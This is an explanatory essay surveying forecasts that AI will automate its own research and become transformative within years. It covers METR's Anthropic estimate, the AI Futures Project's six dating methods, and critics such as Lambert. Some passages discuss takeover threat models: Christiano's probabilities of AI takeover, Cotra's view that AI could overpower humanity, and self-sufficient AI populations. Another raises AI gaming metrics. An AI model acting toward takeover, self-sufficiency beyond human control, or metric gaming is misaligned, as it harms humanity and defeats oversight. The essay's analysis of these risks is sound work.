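# Autonomous AI development and the argument that transformative AI is years, not decades, away

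## What the claim says and where it came from

Autonomous AI development means AI systems designing, training and testing their successors with no essential human contribution. Some researchers argue that this is only a few years away and that AI would then improve much faster than it does now. Unless governments regulate it or developers slow down, they say, it would transform human life, and perhaps even human nature, within years rather than decades. Other researchers expect fast but steady progress, and a third group expects the change to take decades.

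Published versions of the claim differ in strength. One of the bluntest comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) wrote that expert estimates of how long AI will take, on its present course, to match and then exceed the full range of human abilities "have fallen from decades (or centuries) to single-digit years". That overstates the agreement among experts. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), published on the institute's website the same month, gave two or three years as a common prediction among company insiders and a couple of decades as the median guess of the wider field.

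*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) presents a more careful version of the claim. Its 22 authors include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They describe AI as "on track to automate most AI R&D work within a few years" (R&D is research and development) and think full automation is also possible. Their timeline covers only the automation, and they treat what would follow as a possibility supported by preliminary evidence.

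### The parts of the claim

The claim has four parts: AI will develop AI without people, this will happen within years, it will transform human life, and all this will happen only if nobody regulates or slows it. A person can accept some of these parts and reject others.

Someone could expect autonomous AI development soon but doubt that transformation will follow. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even AI with superhuman ability across the board might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulatory compliance all take time. On that view, AI could run its own research by 2030, and hospitals and farms could still look familiar in 2035.

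The reverse position is also coherent. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, describes "cognitive industrialisation", in which intellectual work that today's systems can do only at great expense becomes a cheap commodity. The report conservatively estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, the cost would fall by a factor of about a million in ten years, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost a little under $1,000. This would have large effects on employment and politics even if the best systems never improved again. The projection assumes that the trend lasts a decade, but it does not require AI to develop AI.

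Others accept the transformation but leave the date open. Ajeya Cotra is a researcher at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. She sees a good chance that the world of 2050 will differ from today's as much as today's differs from that of hunter-gatherers (Wilbin 2026, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan*). Someone could agree with her without believing that the change will come by 2030. The wording about human nature is even vaguer, since it could refer to human biology or only to the conditions in which people live.

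The proviso about regulation concerns what people will choose to do, not what the technology makes possible. Aguirre calls superintelligence "far from inevitable" and proposes legal caps on how much computation developers may use. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, also notes in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that the dates move later if companies or governments act together to limit the pace. A reader who expects governments to step in could therefore accept the forecast, with its proviso, and still expect transformative AI not to arrive on that schedule.

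### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Its core is a neural network, a mathematical structure made of billions or trillions of numbers called weights. During training, a computer runs examples through the network, scores the output, adjusts the weights slightly to improve the score, and repeats this an enormous number of times. A language model usually learns to predict text first. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. The main training run can take three months or more.

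Four ingredients decide how good the result is.

- **Training compute** is the amount of calculation that goes into the run. It depends on how good the chips are and how many of them the company can afford.
- **Algorithms** are the design of the network and the rules for adjusting its weights. With better algorithms a developer reaches the same performance with less compute.
- **Data** is the material the model learns from: text, code, human demonstrations and, more and more, problems with answers that a computer can check.
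- **Experiments** are the trials, mostly on smaller models, by which researchers find out which ideas deserve a place in the expensive run. They use compute too.

Genewein and colleagues roughly estimate how fast these inputs grow each year. Compute per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware by about 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by about 3. Multiplying these factors gives 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute", meaning compute adjusted for better algorithms. Because each factor is uncertain, their product is even more uncertain.

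AI could take over some of this work more easily than the rest. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems already write most of the code at the companies that build them. The systems also produce training data by attempting problems in mathematics and programming and learning from which attempts succeed. Experiments are harder to automate. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the non-profit best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, separates coding from "research taste", the skill of setting directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Progress in research taste is more uneven. Chan and colleagues report that one automated system generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. Yet GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks at OpenAI that experienced researchers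 complete in hours or days.

Most arguments for a near date rest on software rather than chips and data centres, because factories take years to build no matter who designs them. A company can put an improved model to work on its successor almost at once. It can also run many copies, since training a model takes roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as running it, according to Hastings-Woodhouse's figures. Chan and colleagues calculate that one leading developer's present compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies now employ thousands. The calculation assumes expert-level AI that costs about as much to run as today's systems.

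Recursive self-improvement is the feedback loop that would result, in which AI improves AI and the improved AI makes the next improvement easier. If the loop is strong enough to fit years of progress into months, it becomes an intelligence explosion.

### The milestones and their order

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches capable humans across nearly all intellectual work, but definitions vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines it as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Aguirre's definition requires autonomy, generality and intelligence together, each at the level of the most capable humans or higher. A system that did excellent work in most occupations but needed constant supervision might meet RAND's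 definition but would not meet Aguirre's.

The AI Futures Project largely gave up the term for this reason and defined a ladder of narrower milestones.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Do all of an AI company's programming, as productively as its human programmers would without AI |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Do all of the company's AI research, so that the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI |
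| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Surpass the company's best researcher by twice the margin that separates the best from the median researcher there |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match or beat top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks, and so automate white-collar work |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | Surpass the best humans by twice the margin that separates them from the median professional, at virtually all intellectual tasks |

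AI development becomes autonomous at the SAR stage. A SAR must also meet the standard for an Automated Coder, so those two stages come in that order by definition. The step from SAR to TED-AI is an empirical guess that an AI specialised in AI research would soon build one that is good at law, medicine and everything else. Mowshowitz expects this to happen quickly. The AI Futures Project calls its conversion from research ability to general ability very rough, and its simulations range from only months between SAR and superintelligence to an intelligence explosion that stalls until more compute arrives. Definitions of superintelligence also differ. Genewein and colleagues reserve the term for systems more capable than large organisations of people, not just more capable than the best individual.

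Transformative AI is defined by its effects, as AI that changes society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, so it does not fit on the ladder. It could come before AGI if cheap, less capable systems spread everywhere, or well after TED-AI if firms and governments were slow to adopt the systems they had. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes another test, which is whether a population of AI systems could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. Such a population would need its own supply of chips and electricity, which research skill alone does not provide. She finds a self-sufficient population plausible within five to ten years.

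### What a date means

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone, and two people with different dates may have different milestones in mind. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task and 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations, as the AI Futures Project notes. The gap is a reason to be cautious about the answers. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could presumably do every job, and much of the 69-year difference probably comes from how the question was worded.

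Mowshowitz lists other endpoints that people mean when they talk about timelines: the first effects in the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, an open takeover by AI, and the death of everyone. Any two of these could be years apart. Definitions explain only part of the disagreement, however. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

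Most forecasters summarise their view with a median, which is the date by which they think the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived, not a prediction that it will arrive that year. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. Someone who heard only the 2032 median would not have known that he saw a 10% chance of it not arriving by 2085. Forecasters also revise their medians. Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo brought his forward from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the group has since moved to earlier dates again.

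Many of these forecasts are conditional. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a SAR in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". A forecaster might give a milestone a 60% chance by a certain date if nobody slows development, and also see a 30% chance of a pause long enough to rule it out. The overall probability is then 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, so one person who says 60% with the condition and another who says 42% without it don't necessarily disagree. A deliberate pause would leave the conditional forecast untested, but a slowdown caused by a shortage of chips or money would count against it, because nobody chose that slowdown.

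### From Turing's lecture to measurement inside companies

In a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Alan Turing argued that once machines began to think they would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, proposed a mechanism. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument contains no date, and it does not show that each improvement would come faster than the last.

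Later writers tried to supply the missing mathematics and dates. Genewein and colleagues trace the mathematics to Ray Solomonoff, who discussed hyperbolic growth in self-improving AI in 1985. Under exponential growth, a quantity rises by the same percentage every year. Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage itself rises as the quantity does, and the equation reaches infinity on a finite date. Physical limits would slow growth in any real system long before then, though nobody knows at what point. The roboticist Hans Moravec forecast in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human level by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. The inventor Ray Kurzweil chose 2029 that same year and has kept to it.

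Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, argued for a fast explosion in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the subject to a wide readership with *Superintelligence* (2014), where he treated the speed of improvement as the skilled effort that goes into improving a system divided by the system's resistance to improvement. An explosion follows if the AI's own contribution to the effort grows faster than the resistance. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, responded to the fast view in *Takeoff Speeds* by arguing for a more gradual rise. None of them could measure the quantities in dispute, because no AI at the time did useful AI research.

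That began to change around 2025. METR had just published RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which it compared AI systems with more than 50 human experts. The systems did better than the experts when both had two hours and worse when both had eight, Hastings-Woodhouse reports. To measure real work inside the companies, four METR researchers then spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. On 5 November 2026, METR published an estimate that capabilities there, as scored on well-specified tests, were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, mostly because of help from AI. The plausible range was about 1.3 to 3 times as fast, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

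Outsiders cannot properly check the estimate because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it would help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI released richer data about its own research later in November and found only a small increase on a similar measure. Cotra, whose employer produced the Anthropic estimate, said the debate most needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

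## The case for years: AI that automates AI research

Most people who think transformative AI is years away think so because they expect AI to take over the work of AI researchers. Their argument has five premises.

1. AI is improving fast at research tasks.
2. AI research is largely digital, and computers can check many of its results.
3. AI will soon match the best human researchers.
4. Automated research will then compress years of progress into months.
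5. The result will spread to all intellectual work.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) cites figures from two companies as signs of fast improvement. At the start of the summer of 2026, the 10% of OpenAI's researchers who used AI most each used about $1,000 worth of internal coding agents a day, and by the end of August they used more than $7,000 worth. Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Both companies produced these figures themselves, and OpenAI's measures how much AI its researchers use, which may differ from how much more they achieve. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses other internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the pieces of real research AI can handle are much shorter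 than influential forecasts assume.

AI research is easier to automate than most sciences. Someone with an idea for a better training algorithm can write the code, train a small model with it and compare the scores. An AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps without a person directing each one, can do the same and try again after every failure, while a biologist has to wait for cells to grow. Some of the work is harder to check, though, because only an expensive training run will show whether an idea that helped a small model also helps a large one, and a company has no quick test for which line of research to pursue over the next six months.

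AI has not yet matched the best researchers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people at Anthropic remain in control and use AI mostly as a research assistant. METR, however, saw signs that AI working entirely on its own would soon contribute more. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028. The claim that AI will soon match the best researchers is therefore an extrapolation, and forecasters spend most of their effort estimating when it will happen.

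The argument depends most on the claim that recursive self-improvement will compress AI progress. If that claim is wrong, a company could hand all its research to AI and still improve its models only somewhat faster than now, because each idea would have to wait for computing power to test it. Law, medicine and engineering might then take another decade or two to automate. The claim about compressed progress also has the least direct evidence, since nobody has yet run an AI company without human researchers.

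Economists have modeled slower change in the rest of intellectual work than the argument implies. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models three paths to 2030. Even on the path labeled extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, and economic growth reaches 15% a year. Some people who hold the five premises think AI might be able to do all of that work before 2028. Slow adoption might explain part of the difference, because firms can take years to use what a system can already do.

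### The AI Futures Project's forecast

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its estimate of progress at Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which could automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had given a SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

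METR's estimate was the biggest reason for the change. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the schedule in their scenario *AI 2027*. Even Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project had pushed back its forecast for fully automated coding by three to five years, largely because it had come to expect less help from AI in the meantime, an expectation that METR's figure contradicted.

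The group then estimated when a SAR would arrive in six ways.

One method extends the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line, which reaches the SAR level in July or September 2027, depending on whether parameter uncertainty is included. The method leaves out any further acceleration from automation, so its date would be too late if AI's contribution kept growing. The date could also be too early, because the method assumes that the pace of an unusually fast year will continue.

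Another method uses labour uplift, or how many times more productive AI makes its users. The group takes workers' own estimates of their uplift, extends them along an exponential curve and arrives at mid-2028, the latest date of the six. Here too it leaves out the effect of automation on the speed of progress, and it suspects an exponential curve rises too slowly, but it also warns that people may overstate their own uplift. Staff at Anthropic, for example, reported in informal polls and interviews that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive.

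A third estimate comes from Anthropic's published graph of how much of its research AI does at each of several levels of automation. If those trends continue, a SAR arrives in late 2027. The method again omits the speed-up that automation would bring. Because companies tend to automate the easiest tasks first, a rise from 1% to 26% may also be a poor guide to how long the last few per cent will take.

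The fourth calculation relates uplift to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Lifland and colleagues infer that each extra point on the index now multiplies AI's contribution to software research by a larger factor than before, and they extrapolate that factor's growth linearly. The result is December 2027 if workers' reports of their uplift are accurate, or July 2027 if AI did no meaningful research in late 2025 and the whole speed-up has happened since. Both dates depend on higher benchmark scores continuing to bring more help with research.

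For a fifth estimate, the group turned to Tom Davidson, who in 2023 had added recursive self-improvement to an older forecast by Ajeya Cotra, as Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts. Davidson's deliberately simple model gives superintelligence in about a year, which would put a SAR somewhere in 2027. This assumes a "software-only singularity", in which software improvements feed on themselves without a matching increase in chips. The model can therefore suggest how fast such an explosion would go, but it is not evidence that one will happen.

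The last and most elaborate method reuses the AI Futures Model, which simulates AI progress many times under different assumptions. The group kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In those, the median date for a SAR was February 2027. These simulations include the effect of further automation. In the median case, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. When the group also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the dates moved later, because most of the simulations it had kept showed faster growth than 1.2 to 1.7 over six months.

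The filter keeps the original model's structure and parameter assumptions, even though that model had just failed to predict the figure used to filter it. Lifland and colleagues investigated why it had failed but reached no firm conclusion. They also published in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main result.

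All six dates fall between February 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker support than six independent estimates would give, because the methods share much of their evidence. Several depend on METR's estimate for Anthropic, and another on Anthropic's account of its own automation. If progress at Anthropic was unusual in 2026, or if METR measured it badly, most of the dates would be wrong in the same direction.

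### Patel and the analogy with mathematics

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. By 13 November he thought AI was a couple of years, possibly only a couple of months, from matching the best humans at AI research. He now expects superintelligence by 2030 and thinks it could plausibly arrive in 2027. He describes superintelligence as AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field. This description is closer to the AI Futures Project's TED-AI than to its definition of superintelligence, which requires AI to surpass the best humans by a wide margin.

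AI's progress in mathematics did much to change Patel's mind. Two years earlier he had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, why language models that knew so much about so many fields could not connect ideas and make discoveries. Patel recalls that in 2023 a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 it could barely solve a problem from a high-school competition. In 2025 AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 it solved open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and in the autumn, by Patel's account, it solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. An American institute offered $1 million for each of these seven famous problems.

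The philosopher Toby Ord objects that proving theorems is only part of mathematics. He sees "very little evidence" that AI systems can "ask powerful questions" or discover important new fields of enquiry. Patel accepts that progress has favoured work that computers can verify, such as finding counterexamples, but replies that AI research depends less on the skills these systems lack. Mathematicians want to understand their subject and value a concept such as group theory far more than the answers to a long list of puzzles. AI companies mainly want to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or a model smarter. They would gain a great deal from a system that tested thousands of modest ideas and kept the ones that helped.

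Patel's main example is the transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that today's language models still use. Many researchers already saw attention, its central component, as a good way to pass information across long sequences. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel's, thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If he is right, a persistent system that combined known ideas might have found one of the field's most valuable advances without any new theory.

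The example is suggestive, but it relies on hindsight. In 2015 researchers had many other components to combine and did not know which combination would matter. Checking is another weak point in the analogy. A computer can verify a formal proof with certainty and little computation, whereas a new training method has to be tested in experiments that compete for computing power, so a system that generated a thousand times as many ideas could not test that many more.

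Later in November, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. If the proof stands, it strengthens Patel's case that AI can advance very quickly where computers can check the answers. It does not answer Ord's objection, because Bernhard Riemann posed the question in 1859.

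In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel called it "totally wrong" to look at GPT-6 and conclude that it could automate all white-collar jobs. He was answering a reader who used AI at work every day and saw nothing like what the essay described. Patel said the models lack basic abilities to learn, which holds down their productivity. His forecast for every other field therefore depends on automated researchers fixing this weakness.

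### Cotra on what a doubling implies

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) called METR's report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. She took no part in the project, did not see the unredacted report and wrote in a personal capacity. She mainly argues that doubling the speed of progress requires much more than doubling researchers' productivity.

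Capabilities depend on both software and the computing power used in training. If only software speeds up, it has to provide all the extra progress. Cotra estimates that software would then have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Genewein and colleagues' estimates of growth rates give a similar answer, about 3.2. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

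Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so software progress does not speed up as much as the researchers do. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally. In her simple economic model, labour then has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour. She estimates an uplift of about 10, with wide uncertainty, and notes that this is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported.

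An uplift of 10 in this sense is worth more than having ten times as many researchers, because large teams spend time on coordination. Cotra compares it to a bubble in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day that passes outside. The estimate depends on her assumption about experiments. If labour mattered more than she supposes, a smaller uplift would produce the same doubling.

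Better AI would speed the researchers up further. If this compounds, Cotra writes, the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. In *Crunch time is now more than ever*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) takes "naively" to acknowledge that the extrapolation is oversimplified, and the word does separate her calculation from a forecast she fully endorses. Still, her views have changed a lot. Her influential 2020 forecast centred on the 2050s for AGI, and in 2022 she moved her own date to 2040, according to Astral Codex Ten. Mother Jones reports that she now thinks AI systems produced by such a feedback loop could quickly develop new weapons and easily overpower humanity in a conflict.

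### Christiano and Amodei

Paul Christiano, who had once argued that AI would advance more gradually than Eliezer Yudkowsky expected, also gave early dates in November. He heads the non-profit Alignment Research Center and used to lead AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board but spoke for himself. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he told Patel there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow down. He put the risk that AI would take over or disempower humanity in that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions that slowed them significantly.

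Christiano's forecast has much in common with Patel's. He expects AI to begin automating AI research as it has automated parts of mathematics, and to bring much faster gains within a year or two. In the Hinton Lectures, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He thought the chance of a takeover would be about 50% if people built AI in the fastest and easiest way they could. He hopes the actual probability is much lower, because he does not expect people to build it that way. He also expects much of the danger to come after the first year.

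Christiano said that no quantitative model supports these numbers. He knows of no set of similar past events from which to calculate a probability, so he regards any figure, whether 10% or 90%, as someone's opinion. He still thinks the risk is high enough to act on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises his advice as pausing algorithmic progress until companies have better security and ways to control AI. Part of Christiano's reasoning is that weak security would let outsiders steal a powerful system, or the techniques for building it, while its developer was trying to delay its release.

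His dates are early even among people who fear such outcomes. Mother Jones found that the consensus among them is still that the extreme risks are a few years away rather than a few months.

Amodei has expressed his position mostly as a call for restraint. After several hacking incidents involving AI agents, he urged every frontier developer to join a voluntary global slowdown, The Indian Express reports. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. Amodei then wrote a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2*, which set out five things that AI legislation should include, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*. A person can favour such a slowdown because of the dangers of present systems, so the appeal does not commit Amodei to a date for a SAR.

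Anthropic's official statements are more specific about research. Its safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company reaches it if capabilities advance twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. In early November, in its filing for a public share offering, it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

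### Mowshowitz's later date

Mowshowitz accepts most of this argument but puts the probability of a SAR in 2027 below 50%, though "not so far under". Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028. He thinks forecasters are right to move their dates earlier, but worries that some have gone too far by treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a realistic possibility.

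Mowshowitz disagrees partly about how forecasters should respond to news. OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing rapid internal progress for months, and he had already adjusted his expectations, so METR's report changed his view only slightly. He suspects that many of the large revisions in November came from forecasters who hadn't believed the companies' earlier reports. If so, part of the sudden shift towards 2027 was a late response to old evidence.

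Mowshowitz also points out that small differences in an exponential trend can produce very different dates. Suppose research uplift stands at 10 and has to reach 100. That takes about 13 months if uplift doubles every four months, and about 20 if it doubles every six. A year of noisy data may not be enough to tell the two rates apart. He concludes that people need plans that would work whether the decisive events came in 2027 or later.

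This camp and its critics also overlap in the probabilities they give. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI more competent than any human expert. Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, gave the same event about a 20% chance. They agreed that the difference was not huge and that even a 20% chance warranted serious preparation.

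### The evidence outsiders cannot check

Forecasters who expect transformative AI soon are open about how poor the public evidence is. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Luisa Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR acknowledges readers have to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. Cotra has asked for more and better data, and Lifland and colleagues make their calculation conditional on METR being right.

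If the true speed-up were 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, the AI Futures Project would have had much less reason to move its forecast to 2027. Assuming AI still caused 80% of the acceleration, progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast because of AI. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had already expected for 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

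## The case for fast progress without an intelligence explosion

Some researchers expect AI to keep improving quickly and change much of the economy, but doubt that a self-reinforcing jump is near. They think AI's help with research will mostly sustain progress as improvements get harder and more expensive. In September, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, described AI as "a tool to sustain progress in the face of exponential costs" in *Where I stand on RSI* (2026). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.

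Further progress takes exponentially more compute because of scaling laws, the regular patterns by which a model's prediction error falls as training compute rises. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Toby Ord interprets these laws to mean that halving the error takes about 20 doublings of compute, roughly a millionfold increase. If AI makes researchers more productive while the next improvement gets harder to find, the two effects could roughly cancel.

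Lambert gave the full argument in an earlier Interconnects essay, *Lossy self-improvement*. Recursive self-improvement requires that models keep building their successors, that each successor brings a larger improvement than the last, and that the process loses no efficiency. Lambert expects friction to undermine all three conditions. AI would become central to research, but in hindsight the trend would look more linear than exponential.

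In METR's November estimate, capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before. That conflicts with the simplest version of this view, in which AI only sustains the old pace of progress. Lambert could still be right that this is a one-time speedup that will not compound.

### The limits of adding more agents

Lambert illustrates the first source of friction with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If *n* workers can share a fraction *p* of a job and the rest has to happen in sequence, the job speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*). If agents can share 80% of a research project, ten agents would make it about 3.6 times as fast and a hundred about 4.8 times, but no number of agents could make it more than five times as fast.

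Lambert thinks a researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents, and some people still gain from 30 or 40. Few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Agents could set tasks for one another, but he expects them to hit a similar limit, because similar models tend to come up with similar solutions.

The argument depends heavily on how much of the work agents can divide among themselves. If they can divide 99% of it instead of 80%, the maximum speed-up is a hundredfold, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of that share for AI research. Mowshowitz reports that METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

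Company politics also slow progress somewhat. AI has so far improved research mostly through small optimisations that cost less than $1 million a day in computing. Lambert doubts that managers would let AI systems spend billions on experiments without people deciding which ones to run. Companies could choose to remove this limit, and he does not consider it a large one.

### Judgement and goals that are hard to specify

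AI agents can already improve a single measure. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch tool, for instance, lets them run experiments that lower a model's prediction error. Lambert objects that a model with a lower error is not always more useful, and that the best researchers have to make many ideas work together across many measures. He estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty in post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, lies in the last 1–3% of performance. He also recalls excitement during his doctorate about AutoML, which aimed to automate model design but never changed his job.

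He expects AI to make the cycle of designing and testing experiments ten times faster soon, but he does not expect the same speedup in forming hypotheses and building intuition, because people still have to understand the results and explain them to colleagues.

Other researchers disagree about how long this will hold progress back. Lambert had GPT-6 Astra summarise their forecasts from a podcast. According to the summary, the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman expected AI to make AI researchers ten times as productive in about two years. Charlie O'Neill, another guest, said it would take five to ten years, because AI is weak at absorbing information and deciding which experiment to run next. By November, Anthropic's staff already estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, so either they greatly overestimated how much it helped or O'Neill's forecast was far too slow.

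Cindy Wu made a related objection in a reply on X to Patel's essay on automated AI research. Before AI can improve a score, someone has to define one that it cannot game, which takes suitable data and training tasks. Wu thinks turning vague goals into such scores is most of the work of building AGI.

Patel replied that AI research already has good metrics. One is how well a model predicts unseen text, which the first stage of training already optimises. Researchers could also test how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether one trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He added that good methods often work for tasks other than the one that inspired them. For example, Google's researchers built the transformer for translation, and it also proved good at generating images.

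The reply does not fully answer Lambert, because it relies on prediction error, and he questions whether that score is linked to usefulness. Patel's other tests are harder to game, but today's models do badly at what the video-game test measures, and researchers cannot learn how to fix that from a test alone.

Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public training datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. The data had improved mainly through better filtering and more synthetic (machine-made) text. AI researchers can do both without being experts in another field, so automated researchers might be able to as well.

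But that result covers only the first stage of training, and Wu's worry applies at least as much to later training, in which a model practises tasks. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that synthetic data has worked well in mathematics and coding, but that AI will probably need new methods to learn from as few examples as people do.

Patel also responded to readers whose own work with AI looked nothing like the essay, arguing that narrow skill in AI research can still produce general gains. GPT-6 cannot edit his videos, but it does nearly everything far better than GPT-3. He expects automated research to produce that much progress in one year. However, the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-6 took about six years and an enormous increase in compute, and automated researchers could not build the chips for such an increase in a year.

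### Alarm inside the companies

Lambert suspects that staff at AI companies overrate the danger partly because of where they work. He describes a frenetic, competitive culture in San Francisco that amplifies any concern about AI. People at OpenAI and Anthropic were already anxious a year earlier, he writes, and seeing thousands of agents work productively beside them was bound to make them more so. He also recalls that the main risks discussed in the safety debates of 2023 and 2024 did not arrive when forecast.

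He holds this view with a lot of uncertainty. The companies may have seen frightening breakthroughs they have not disclosed, and he would change his forecast if AI produced foundational, imaginative advances of its own.

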